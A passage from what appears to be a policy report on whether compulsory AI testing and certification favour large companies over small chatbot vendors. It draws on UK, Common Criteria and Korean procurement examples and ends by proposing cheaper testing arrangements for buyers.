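Critics argue that compulsory checks protect large companies from competition. A $20,000 test costs two cents per conversation for a chatbot that handles a million conversations a year, but $2 for one that handles 10,000. A large company can also spread the work of preparing documents over several products, and it already employs lawyers who know what to write.

The UK government roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity certification scheme for computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. ICAEW, the accountancy institute, similarly says that certifying testers' methods in Britain could put small providers at a disadvantage. Buyers might then have fewer testers to choose from and face higher prices.

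An earlier study by Frontier Economics, published in DSIT's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, estimated that a central AI regulator would cost Britain £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changing the rules for each sector would. That supports relying on existing regulators, as Singapore does. But the figure covers regulation as a whole, not testing specifically, and doesn't account for any harm that a stricter regulator would prevent.

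Checks can also help small firms. A bank may buy from a well-known company without much evidence, but an unknown vendor has to prove itself, and passing a recognised test is cheaper than spending ten years building a reputation. Korea's procurement scheme similarly accepts a document in place of a record of past deliveries. Whether a check favours incumbents therefore depends largely on its price and on whether a company can reuse the result. A $20,000 test that eight buyers accept costs a small vendor $2,500 per sale, while paying for eight separate tests could use up its profit.

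Buyers can reduce vendors' testing costs and still get evidence. The cancer centre in Korea could ask every bidder for results from a free testing tool, then pay for an outside test of the two or three finalists. Small vendors would not have to spend $20,000 on testing for a contract they might lose, and the tester would work for the buyer.
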